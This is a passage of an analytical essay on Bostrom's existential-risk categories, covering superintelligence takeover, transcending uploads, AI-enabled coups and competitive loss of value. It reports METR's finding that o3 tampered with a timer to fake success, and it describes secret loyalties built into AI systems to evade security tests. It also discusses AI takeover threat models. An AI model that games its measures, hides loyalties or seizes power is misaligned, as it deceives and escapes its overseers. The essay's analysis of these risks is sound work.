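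The simplest explanation is that Bostrom was not being careful. In the bang entry he wrote that the machine's goals might lead it to annihilate "humankind", the looser word he also used just after defining existential risk. If we read the definition of a bang as the sudden extinction of human beings, the entry is in the right place. But the longer phrase in the definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", is useful in other cases. If a plague killed every biological human in a world where millions of uploads were living well, that would be horrible, but it would be strange to put it in the same category as an asteroid that leaves only bacteria.

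Another solution is to say that machines are not alive. Biologists might agree, but then uploads would not be alive either, since they are also computer programs, and Bostrom treated their takeover as a form of posthumanity. Perhaps uploads count because they begin as human beings and keep their memories, values and consciousness, whereas a machine built from scratch has no such connection with us.

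But Bostrom did not draw this line consistently. In his appendix he grouped "uploads and machine intelligences" together as beings that might evolve in a posthuman world. In his note on the machine that holds humanity back, he assumed that a less limited superintelligence could be a form of posthumanity. If so, the machine that kills us and then fills the solar system with computers might also be a form of posthumanity.

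His definition of posthumanity gives the opposite result. It requires a society of enhanced beings that we might one day be able to become. The mathematical machine is not posthuman on this definition, because it is a single device and no human became it. If it also counts as intelligent life, the scenario falls outside all four categories. Life survives, so it is not a bang. Human life does not continue, so it is not a crunch, and shrieks and whimpers both require posthumanity. The war with human-level robots has the same problem, because victorious robots would be intelligent and from Earth, but no more enhanced than we are.

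A third possibility is that the machine doesn't last. Solving a mathematical problem is what Yudkowsky called a "once-off" goal, which nothing can undo once it is achieved. After that, the machine has no reason to keep existing. He thought it might stop acting, keep pursuing a leftover subgoal, or act at random in something like an epileptic fit. If it stopped acting and eventually decayed, intelligent life from Earth would be extinct, and the scenario would fit the definition of a bang exactly.

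This solution depends too much on the choice of problem. It would be odd to categorize a human extinction by whether the problem given to the machine had a final answer. A machine that had to find as many prime numbers as possible would never finish. Even a machine that had found a proof might keep checking it, because it could never be completely certain that it had made no mistake.

The remaining solution appeals to value. A machine that only calculates might have no experiences, in which case its survival would preserve nothing we care about. Bostrom's definition of a bang does involve value judgements. He admitted that it assumes being alive is not worse than not existing, and said that if this were false, humanity's voluntary extinction would not be an existential disaster. In his appendix, he also worried that the activities that succeed in future might not involve consciousness.

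This is probably the best account of why the mathematical machine is a disaster, but it doesn't make it a bang. An unconscious calculator is an extreme case of curtailed potential, and so belongs nearer to the shrieks, where Bostrom had already listed a superintelligence with faulty goals. The likeliest explanation is that he sorted the two entries by whether people die and only afterwards, if at all, asked what the machine was. (In his 2013 scheme, unconscious machines that replace us count as a flawed form of technological maturity.)

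The later essay *Existential risks are not just about humanity* replaces Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" with "humanity or its descendants", so that another intelligent species evolving on Earth after our extinction would not count as our survival. Bostrom observed in 2009 that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of the future of humanity. The new wording is less helpful with machines. We would have made the superintelligence, and perhaps taught it most of what it knew, but few people would call a machine that killed them their descendant merely because they had built it.

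Torres, who co-wrote the history of the field mentioned earlier, asked whether our extinction by a superintelligence would be bad, and compared three kinds of view. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of everything it prevents. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if we did not exist.

In the mathematical case people die against their will, so a supporter of the equivalence view can condemn the outcome without asking anything about the machine. The nature of the machine matters to someone with a further-loss view, because a machine civilization full of happy and creative minds might make up for some of the loss. Bostrom's classification rests on a view of this kind, so he has to consider the machine's status, while most people would just say that everyone was dead and would not face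 this problem.

### The scenario in 2025

By 2025 Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic than in the document Bostrom had cited. In September of that year, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is the fullest recent restatement of the scenario, and it differs from Bostrom's version mainly in how the machine gets its goals.

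In Bostrom's version, somebody programs the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies no longer program goals into their most capable systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers inside a system until it does well on its training tasks, and they cannot tell from the numbers what it has come to pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving offspring and produced people who like sweet things and invented calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence trained this way would probably have aims that nobody chose, and that it would destroy us while using the Earth's resources to pursue them.

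This is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. His scenario required somebody to make a particular mistake, one that Yudkowsky had once thought only a fool would make. On the new account, the mistake is the normal result of the method, and avoiding it would take knowledge that nobody yet has. If the comparison with evolution is sound, the word "programmed" in the title of Bostrom's entry is out of date, but the rest of the entry still holds.

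There was also evidence by then of real systems pursuing the wrong target. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, described models that cheated on its programming tasks. For example, when METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, the model tampered with the timer used to measure success, so that the program appeared fast however slow it was.

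This is the kind of harmless laboratory mistake that Yudkowsky said in 2001 we should expect if the problem was serious. It differs from Bostrom's scenario because the model had no evident long-term aim and cheated within a task that lasted hours at most. The finding supports the claim that a system can satisfy the measure of a goal without achieving the goal's purpose. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would have a single lasting goal and pursue it at everyone's expense.

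Bostrom's other conditions did not hold in 2025. No system had an enormous intellectual advantage over humanity, and several companies had models of similar ability, so none was clearly going to end up without rivals. Developers could also withdraw or retrain a model after discovering a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares were predicting what would happen once these conditions changed.

Loosemore raised an older objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which examined predictions that a highly intelligent machine would do terrible things even though people had programmed it to be friendly. He found these predictions "logically incoherent" and argued that a system designed this way would immediately detect its own flaw. The objection has some merit, since a machine that understands people well enough to defeat them should also understand that nobody who asks for a proof wants to be dismantled.

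The usual reply is that the machine can know what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it, because knowing someone's purpose is different from sharing it. Yudkowsky's reassurance in 2001 applied to an AI that already had friendliness as its supergoal, and so had a reason to change a plan it noticed was unfriendly. A machine whose supergoal is the proof would also notice that its plan was unfriendly, but would carry it out anyway.

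METR's findings support the reply. Its testers reported that the models showed awareness that cheating went against the user's intentions, and disavowed it when asked, but cheated anyway. Loosemore could answer that these systems are far from the coherent, self-examining intelligence he had in mind, which would correct the inconsistency. But he would then have to explain why it would do so by acting on our intentions rather than by dropping whatever concern it had for them.

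A more practical objection is that people will have many chances to correct such faults. Companies build a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can study each one's failures before building the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the method has to work the first time it is used on a system capable of killing us, and that success with weaker systems does not guarantee this. Developers might find the faults that a weak model hides badly but miss those of a stronger model that is better at hiding them.

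How convincing this is depends mainly on how much more capable each system is than the last. If the gains are small, most of what developers learned from one system should still apply to the next, and the first dangerous system might do limited damage before somebody stopped it. If a single step leads from a manageable system to one far more capable than humans, those lessons may not apply, and Bostrom's account of the first superintelligence needs few changes.

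## Takeover by a transcending upload or by the owners of the first superintelligence

The two other named shrieks on Bostrom's list could happen without anyone making a mistake about a machine's goals. In both, someone gets the world they wanted, and the disaster is that they wanted too little or wanted it for too few people. In one, the winner is a human mind running on a computer, which Bostrom called a transcending upload. In the other, it is a small group that controls the first superintelligence.

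### From one uploaded mind to one will

An upload runs on a computer that emulates the original brain. Bostrom's takeover scenario has seven steps, though he didn't number them:

1. Uploads arrive before human-level AI.
2. Someone speeds up or otherwise enhances one of them.
3. The enhanced upload designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one again.
4. This happens suddenly, while everyone else stays at a roughly human level.
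5. The leader's intelligence gives it great power.
6. It prevents other people from uploading.
7. The world comes to reflect the preferences of one egoistic mind.

Bostrom only asked his readers to suppose that uploads come first. He cited an essay that argues for it, *If Uploads Come First* by Robin Hanson (1994), later an economist at George Mason University. Hanson wrote after nine years in AI research that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever attempt, and that copying a brain might be easier. Engineers would need a good enough model of each small part, such as a synapse or a cell, and a record of how the parts connect, but they wouldn't need to know how the whole brain thinks. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

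If superintelligent AI is developed before uploading, an upload probably couldn't take over, because a stronger mind would already exist. The danger would then come from a flawed superintelligence or from the people who own it.

Bostrom mentioned three ways to enhance an upload: running it faster, giving it more computing resources, and streamlining its architecture. The first is the simplest because it requires only a faster computer. The table shows the calculation for an upload running at 1,000 times human speed.

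| Time on the calendar | Time the upload experiences |
|---|---|
| 8.8 hours | 1 year |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 19 years |
| 30 days | 82 years |

A month's head start would therefore be worth about two working lives of thought. But Hanson pointed out that the rest of the world, including its computers, would seem slow to a fast upload. A week-long experiment would feel to it like nineteen years. He also suspected that uploads might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. At this speed, an upload would experience three hundred years in under four months. It could go back to an earlier backup, but it would lose whatever it had learned since.

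If speed is the only enhancement available, the leading upload is an extremely experienced human being. Bostrom's scenario requires more than that, so the upload must redesign itself. Hanson expects uploads first because engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, but this counts against Bostrom's scenario, since the resulting upload wouldn't understand its brain either, and being software would give it no special insight. Its one advantage over a neuroscientist is that it can copy itself, change something in each copy, and rerun the test from an identical starting point. Nobody knows whether this kind of trial and error could produce a superhuman mind.

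Even successful self-improvement might not be sudden. Suppose an upload starts at ordinary human speed and needs ten years of thought to design a version that thinks twice as fast. If every later redesign takes the same amount of thought, the next one takes five years, the one after that two and a half, and the infinite series would finish within twenty years, though hardware limits would stop it before then. If each redesign is instead twice as hard as the last, each one takes ten years, and rivals have decades to catch up.

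An upload that began at 1,000 times human speed would finish the first series in about a week, and even in the second series it would double its speed about every four days. So how suddenly a takeover happens depends on how quickly the problems get harder and how fast computers are when uploading first works. With a slow enough start, other people would upload and enhance themselves too, and the world might end up with many superhuman minds of similar ability.

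Bostrom wrote only that enormous intellectual superiority "may well" bring power. But an early upload is a program on a computer that probably belongs to somebody else, who can pause it or restore an earlier version. Until it has money, allies or machines under its control, it can only persuade people, and if it never gets beyond that, it remains captive.

The last two steps depend on the upload's character. A powerful upload that let others follow would have to share the world with them, and the result might be far from narrow. A generous one could use its position to protect everybody. Bostrom called a world with one independent agent at the top a singleton, and he allowed that it could contain a great diversity of groups and individuals. In his advice on which technologies to develop first, he also left open the possibility that it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading rather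 than through AI. He gave no reason there, but an upload would at least begin with a human being's values, which could be good or bad depending on the person.

### Why it is a shriek, and how it could be worse than a bang

The outcome is a shriek because posthumanity is reached, in the form of an enhanced mind that began as a human being. Bostrom's definition of posthumanity requires a society, and one mind hardly counts as a society, but an upload could make as many copies of itself as it liked.

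The upload could take over without killing anyone. People might live on for centuries at a roughly human level under its rule, denied the chance to upload. If it did kill everyone, the outcome would still be a shriek under Bostrom's definitions, since intelligent life from Earth would survive in the upload.

That last judgement depends on the upload being conscious. Hanson noted that some people would doubt that a brain model felt anything, although it would have to act as if it did. If they are right, an upload that killed everyone would leave a world run by something with a person's habits but no experiences. Bostrom avoided the problem by assuming that a successful upload preserves consciousness.

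Bostrom conceded in a parenthesis that the world of an egoistic upload could, in the worst case, be "worse than worthless". A lifeless Earth contains nothing good or bad, so a world worse than that has to contain more bad than good, most obviously because the minds in it suffer. Hanson's essay gives a small-scale example, in which a criminal who stole a single copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves "in various hidden corners". A cruel upload that controlled all the world's computers could do the same thing with nobody left to discover it.

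This doesn't fit the definition of a shriek very well. An "extremely narrow band" of what is possible and desirable suggests a world with too little good in it, but doesn't indicate how much bad it may contain. Bostrom put worlds that lack good and worlds full of bad in the same category. The four categories therefore can't be ranked by severity, because the worst shrieks are worse than a quick and complete extinction.

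### Hanson's many competing uploads

Hanson began from the same supposition but expected billions of uploads and no single winner. He thought investors would pay to create uploads because uploads could do work, and that the economics of copying would then multiply them.

His example is a contract lawyer who has uploaded and is considering whether to copy herself. The copy would have to borrow money to pay for a new brain and body. If it could earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living, she might agree. She might keep agreeing to more copies until wages had fallen to the lowest level she would accept. A few uploads like her would be enough to push down the wages of all contract lawyers, and a large fraction of them could be copies of one woman.

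Hanson nevertheless thought that most people could benefit. Total wealth would grow, and anyone who owned land, shares or a stake in the loans could stop working and still get richer. He recommended taxing uploads if politicians had to do something, and advised against forbidding them.

This picture includes plenty of inequality. Hanson wrote that some uploads might be "gods" compared with others, and that copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job. Even so, the winners depend on other people. They have debts, customers and rivals, and they compete with their own copies, who may be loyal or may fight constantly. Competition might also slowly remove whatever made the uploads' lives worth living, an outcome Bostrom classed as a whimper.

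Hanson considered a takeover by force. He asked readers to imagine short people revolting tonight and killing all the tall people. They could, but they don't, partly because blond people might be killed next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to live and trade among ordinary people, and he thought it unwise to treat uploads as property.

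This argument works well against the fear that uploads as a class would turn on humans, but much less well against Bostrom's scenario, whose leader needs no coalition and has no reason to worry about the aftermath. Hanson's world avoids such a leader because he assumes that uploads keep ordinary human minds for a long time. He expected people to eventually learn enough about the brain to modify it substantially, and he thought the upload era would end then. The two accounts therefore differ mainly over how soon after the first uploads people gain this knowledge.

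Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being short for emulation. According to Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson tries to work out how the world would change once people could upload their minds. The typical em in the book runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, but their world is still crowded and competitive.

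Carl Shulman described a scenario between these two in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He argued that competition would favour groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could coordinate far better than any human organisation, which might help solve global problems or make it easier to override human values. This undermines Hanson's comparison with short people, who have little in common except their height, whereas a million copies of one person might trust each other completely. A group like this could take the role of Bostrom's single upload even if its members were no cleverer than the person they were copied from.

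In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded that developing brain emulation earlier is probably safer, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, since more people would then be among the first uploads. In their view, much depended on computer security, because a hostile upload could grow quickly if other people's processors were easy to take over.

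Hanson had already argued in 1994 that if politicians delay uploading, computers will keep improving in the meantime, so the first uploads would start out faster and the early leaders would gain a bigger advantage. Anyone worried about Bostrom's scenario might therefore want uploading to come soon, even if they also worry about uploads in general.

### How close brain emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the causes inside the brain. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Bostrom's uploads must be emulations,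 because a simulation cannot preserve the person.

By this standard, no one has emulated the whole brain of any organism. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams (connectomes) only for small animals such as the nematode worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully corrected only 104.

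A wiring diagram also leaves out how strongly each connection acts and which chemicals affect it. Researchers need to record living brains to find this out. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best efforts cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and half the worm's neurons. Researchers do not yet know whether they can infer connection strengths and chemical effects from structure alone. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

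Computing power is less of an obstacle than scanning or modelling. Large clusters of processors have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain, although with very simplified neurons. More detailed models of mammal brains still strain memory and the connections between chips. If computers continue to improve while scanning lags behind, the first human upload could run fast from the start, a scenario Eckersley and Sandberg thought riskier.

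In 2026, the company Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company planned to emulate a mouse within two years and hoped eventually to emulate a human.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with her team in *The digital sphinx*. They attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly and got the fly to walk using reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that Eon had also used reinforcement learning to join its pieces together, although The Decoder had presented the company's approach as an alternative to such techniques. A neuroscientist not involved in the study told The Transmitter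 that any random network might have produced a walking fly in the same way.

Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, partly agreed, saying that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Shiu is a co-author of the 2025 survey that separates simulation from emulation. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation, said that proper validation would mean checking whether the activity inside the 125,000 neurons matched known biological patterns. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that critics also raised the more basic question of how the model could control a body when it appeared to have no equivalent of a spinal cord.

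A map published in September 2026 fills that gap. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, announced that the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners had mapped a male fly's brain and central nervous system. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years and 44 person-years of manual checking. At the same rate, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 23 million person-years to check. Automated tracing is improving fast, so nobody expects to do it that way, but the figure gives some idea of how far off a human map is.

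Two days after the map came out, a graduate student, Evan Smith, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a demonstration in which the map apparently steered a fly in the computer game Minecraft. 新智元 took this as a sign that whole-brain emulation was coming within reach of individuals, but the map was the difficult part, and it took ten years. Smith had also not released his code when the article appeared, and the worm-brained fly shows that a convincing flight proves little.

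The episode is more informative about AI than about brains. A general-purpose AI system did skilled engineering work in two days, while the most advanced brain models were still at the level of insects and had not passed the tests required to count as emulations. Hanson had expected emulations to come first. In a talk with the same title as his book *The Age of Em*, he reported asking researchers with at least twenty years in AI how far their field had moved toward human ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, which would put human-level AI two to four centuries away at a constant pace, but the pace has not been constant.

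Bostrom's supposition that uploads come first therefore looks unlikely, though it could still come true if AI progress stopped and neuroscience continued. AI might also speed up brain mapping, as it already does by tracing neurons, but a greater speedup would require AI that was already more capable. A transcending upload is now more likely to be a person who uploads with the help of a superintelligence, in which case it matters who controls the superintelligence.

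### The owners of the first superintelligence

Bostrom discussed takeover by the owners of the first superintelligence in about two sentences, within his entry on a repressive totalitarian world regime. A small group could form such a regime if it controlled the first superintelligence and could select its goals. If the superintelligence arose suddenly and was powerful enough to take over the world, the posthuman world might reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers. Whether this outcome would count as a shriek depends on those values.

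To take over, the owners of the first superintelligence must give it the goals they intend, and it must keep them. The builders of the flawed superintelligence fail at this. An upload avoids the difficulty because it holds the power itself and acts on its own preferences. The owners must also agree among themselves, or one of them must be able to shut out the others.

Bostrom assumed a machine strong enough to give a few people power over everyone else, but didn't otherwise explain how they could hold it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a mechanism that doesn't require a machine able to defeat the whole world. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and any of these helpers may refuse. Once AI systems can do these jobs, a leader can replace the people who might refuse.

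They describe three routes. A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to that person alone. Someone in an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later carry out a coup for their maker. Or a few officials could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking until nobody could resist. The second route suggests how the "designers" Bostrom mentions in passing could take over without owning the machine.

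A coup of this sort could happen in an established democracy, and with AI well short of the superintelligence Bostrom imagined. Preventing one would also be a more ordinary task. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers write and enforce rules against helping with coups, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share advanced capabilities with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy the AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. These measures require time and more than one supplier, and there might be neither if the first superintelligence arrived as suddenly as Bostrom imagined.

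Most such coups would not be existential disasters, because a dictatorship in one country, however terrible, is a local catastrophe. To be existential, it would have to spread to the whole world and last. AI makes both easier to imagine. Past dictatorships have fallen when rulers died or their soldiers changed sides. A regime whose soldiers and police were machines would no longer be vulnerable to their changing sides, and if its ruler could upload, the ruler's death might not end it either.

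This risk is also connected to flawed superintelligence, which the 2002 list enters separately. A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* post argued that a human coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to do the work, and they couldn't easily use people to control it, since they are trying to do without other people. If so, a group that set out to cause the third shriek could quite easily cause the second.

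## Whimpers: the gradual loss of value through competition

Unlike the AI scenarios among the bangs and shrieks, Bostrom's main whimper doesn't require anyone or anything to win. A posthuman civilization is already thriving, but its members compete with one another, and over a long period those who live in ways we would value lose out to those who don't.

Bostrom thought this scenario was conceptually more complicated than most of the others and explained it in an appendix of eleven numbered steps, which he offered as a "suggestive narrative" and not as a proof. The full argument is in a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004). He circulated a draft of it in May 2001.

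### Fast copying and expensive hobbies

Human evolution is slow because generations are at least about fifteen years apart. Uploads and artificial minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would need no childhood. If one mind and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days. In practice the computers would probably run out first, and the minds would then have to compete for them.

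Selection acts faster when generations are shorter. Bostrom added that digital minds might rewrite themselves before any rival had beaten them, if they could predict which traits would win.

Bostrom explained in the companion paper why nothing like this happens today. Most people have far fewer children than they could, because our desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible, for example, would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Low fertility and the slow pace of pregnancy and childhood have let economies grow faster than populations, so average incomes have risen. Neither limit would apply to minds that copied themselves freely, and average income would fall close to subsistence.

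Minds with so few resources can't waste any, and Bostrom feared that much of what we value would count as waste. He used "hobby" to mean any activity that uses resources but isn't the most productive use of them. Love, jokes, art, sport and conversation might all be hobbies in this sense. Play evolved in humans and other primates because it was useful, but the useful activities of the future might be ones we find worthless.

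He described two ways this could happen. In one, uploads save money by contracting out parts of their own minds. An upload might hire one specialist module to do arithmetic, then another to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to run its personal life. Modules that follow a common standard are cheaper to combine, so everyone is under pressure to use them. The economy might end up full of systems more intricate than anything that exists now, with nobody in it who feels anything. Bostrom compared such systems to companies and states, which we don't usually think have feelings beyond those of their members. He did not mind machines replacing biological humans, since he saw no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon, but he thought it would be a disaster if the machines that replaced them had no feelings.

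In the other scenario the minds stay conscious but do nothing except drab, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This is a better test of what somebody thinks is valuable, because there are still people who could benefit from all the wealth, but they never do.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

Agents who keep spending on such things, whom Bostrom called hobbyists, can lose relatively or absolutely. A relative loss means their share of all resources keeps shrinking, though their own holdings may be growing. In an absolute loss, their holdings shrink too, until the hobbyists die out.

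Bostrom gave no figures, so the ones in this example are only illustrative. Suppose hobbyists and workers start with equal wealth. The workers reinvest all their income, and their wealth grows by 3 percent a year, continuously compounded. The hobbyists spend a tenth of their income on hobbies and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 2.7 percent.

| Years | Hobbyists' wealth (start = 1) | Workers' wealth (start = 1) | Hobbyists' share of the total |
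|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| 500 | 730,000 | 3.3 million | 18% |
| 1,000 | 530 billion | 10.7 trillion | 4.7% |

After a thousand years, the hobbyists own only about 5 percent of everything but are 530 billion times richer than when they started. In 2002 Bostrom left open whether an outcome like this would be a whimper, saying it depended on how much potential was lost. In 2004 he called it a disaster even if the hobbyists survived indefinitely, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that the hobbyists could have put to better use.

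Whether the hobbyists have lost anything seems to depend on where the workers' 95 percent came from. If the workers produced wealth that would not otherwise have existed, the hobbyists have lost nothing. Bostrom accepted this when he wrote that robots that had no feelings but owned property could in theory make hobbyists better off by increasing total wealth. But if the workers merely reached the stars first, the hobbyists have lost whatever they would have done there.

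Exponential growth can't last. Bostrom pointed out that a population can grow exponentially, but a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially. Once resources stop growing, the hobbyists keep what they have if property rights are perfectly enforced, but if enforcement is weak, the workers can keep gaining at the hobbyists' expense.

Suppose there is room for twenty billion minds, at first half workers and half hobbyists, and the ratio of workers to hobbyists rises by a constant 0.3 percent a year. About 950 million hobbyists remain after 1,000 years, and the last one disappears after roughly 7,900. If the ratio rose by 0.3 percent a day, which is not a large advantage for minds that can copy themselves daily, the last hobbyist would disappear in about 22 years.

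This could happen without a war. The workers could take the hobbyists' property in a coup, but Bostrom also mentioned small thefts and lobbying for unfair laws. Hobbyists could steal too, but he expected them to lose more than they took because they are less productive.

### The race for unclaimed stars

Even perfect enforcement protects only what somebody already owns, and almost all of the universe is unowned. On this point Bostrom cited Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), an economic model of interstellar colonization.

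In the model, colonists land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards further oases. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because a prior claim seems hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies have different goals and are free to act as they like. Hanson concluded that after a very long time, the colonists at the frontier would be those who had moved outwards fastest, since anyone slower would have fallen behind.

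A colony that stays longer at an oasis can launch more seeds but loses time. Hanson wrote the frontier colonists' problem as maximizing *x*/*T*, where *x* is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next and *T* is the time between them. *G*, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive, must be at least 1. The fastest strategy has *G* equal to exactly 1, because if it were higher, some colonists could leave a little earlier, still meet the constraint, and pull ahead.

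The frontier colonists grow as fast as they can at each oasis, then lose nearly all of that growth in flight. A colony that launched a million seeds would expect one to succeed. Selection removes from the frontier any colonists who stop to enjoy an oasis.

In Bostrom's summary, the cosmic commons "could be burnt up", but Hanson described a less complete destruction. He compared the colonization wave to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would skip projects that take too long to be worthwhile, such as collecting most of a star's light. The model predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources, and Hanson thought it might explain why we see no aliens even if a wave had already passed this way.

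Hanson noted that a slower wave might follow the first and take the resources it had ignored, though he admitted that he had not really analysed this. Slower colonists could have quite different preferences, and the model allows some of them to be hobbyists. They might find the best sites gone, but it would be odd to say that the future had lost nearly all its value if most of its matter were still there for somebody to enjoy.

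The model also depends on many successive generations. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts it with a different way of settling the universe, in which a civilization uses limited resources to send probes over very long distances. According to the paper, there would then be few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. A civilization that did most of its settling in two or three very long jumps would hardly evolve on the way.

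### Whether selection has to destroy value

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. This view holds that because evolution has produced consciousness, language and reason, we can trust it to continue in the same direction. Bostrom replied that our own history is poor evidence for this. Even if life had died out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, the survivors would see only success when they looked back. He concluded only that we have no strong reason to believe the default course is either good or bad.

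Some apparently useless behaviour survives competition because it advertises a good quality. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, and people may tell jokes and write poems for similar reasons. If future minds also need to show off, some hobbies might survive. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt this. Many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads don't need. Auditors could check a digital mind's abilities directly, much as a bank checks a customer's accounts instead of judging their wealth by their watch. And displays aren't necessarily valuable, as when chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, competed by destroying their own wealth.

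The point about auditors seems the most important, since auditing would remove the need for display altogether. But it would do so only for qualities that auditors know how to inspect. If some of the most useful qualities, such as originality, show only in what a mind does when nobody has set it a task, play might survive.

Outsourcing may also be less efficient than it sounds. Bostrom conceded that a module for mathematics might have to be compatible with the module for language, and both with the one that makes decisions. The best bundle of modules could then be about the size of a human mind. He saw no compelling reason to count on this, since our minds may be optimal only for brains made of neurons, but there doesn't seem to be a compelling reason to assume the opposite either.

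A more general objection is that hobbyists could be patient. In the example above, their share shrinks only because they spend as they go. If they reinvested everything for a thousand years, they would keep their half and could then have far more fun than if they had started at once. Bostrom considered a version of this and gave three reasons for scepticism: somebody might rob them, their values might change before they started enjoying themselves, and people who only want hobbyists to exist in the distant future may each leave it to others to provide the resources.

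The last reason has little force against hobbyists who are saving for their own enjoyment. The worry about changing values is more serious. An agent that behaves exactly like a worker for a million years differs from a worker only in what it intends to do afterwards, and selection doesn't preserve an intention that hasn't yet affected the agent's behavior.

However, the technology that would speed up selection among digital minds would also give them some ways to preserve their intentions that animals never had. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly reliable. Bostrom suggested in a note that an upload could also make a copy of itself and give the copy authority to undo any change the original would not have approved.

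He was also less sure in 2004 that hobbyists would die out in a struggle over resources. He had written in the 2002 appendix that without nearly perfect property rights "we would have to fear" their extinction. In the later paper he adds that a war would probably be between mixed alliances, not between all the hobbyists and all the workers. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently, perhaps by letting others scan and modify their motives. Hobbyists who joined the winning side and survived the war could then be safe forever.

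### The singleton as a remedy

If the default course is nonetheless bad, one response is to prevent ruthless competitors from existing, which Bostrom thought hopeless. Some people alive now would upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them multiply, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Preventing new ones from arising might require a society that allowed no experiments.

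Bostrom preferred to change what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize hobbyists, so that living a rich and interesting life became a good way to prosper. But a country that did this would grow more slowly than one that didn't, and even the fear of falling behind might be enough to make it cut its subsidies. Selection would then act on states instead of individuals. Only a singleton, a world order with one independent agent at the top, avoids this problem, because it has no rivals.

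The singleton could be a democratic world government or, in the 2002 appendix, a friendly superintelligence. In the companion paper, Bostrom added a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a shared moral code that enforced itself. The classification thus presents a friendly superintelligence as a remedy for one existential disaster, though it twice lists a badly programmed one as a cause.

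A singleton can take so many forms that the claim is almost true by definition. Any arrangement that reliably controlled selection everywhere, including a treaty that everyone kept, would count as one. This makes the conclusion harder to deny but less informative. Hanson (2008) made a similar point without using the word "singleton", writing that how our descendants treat the resources at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

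It is much less clear that a singleton would be safer than competition. Bostrom's list includes misguided world government among the crunches and a repressive global regime among the shrieks. He admitted in 2004 that a singleton might reduce some risks while increasing the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent, and he treated what people should promote now as a separate question.

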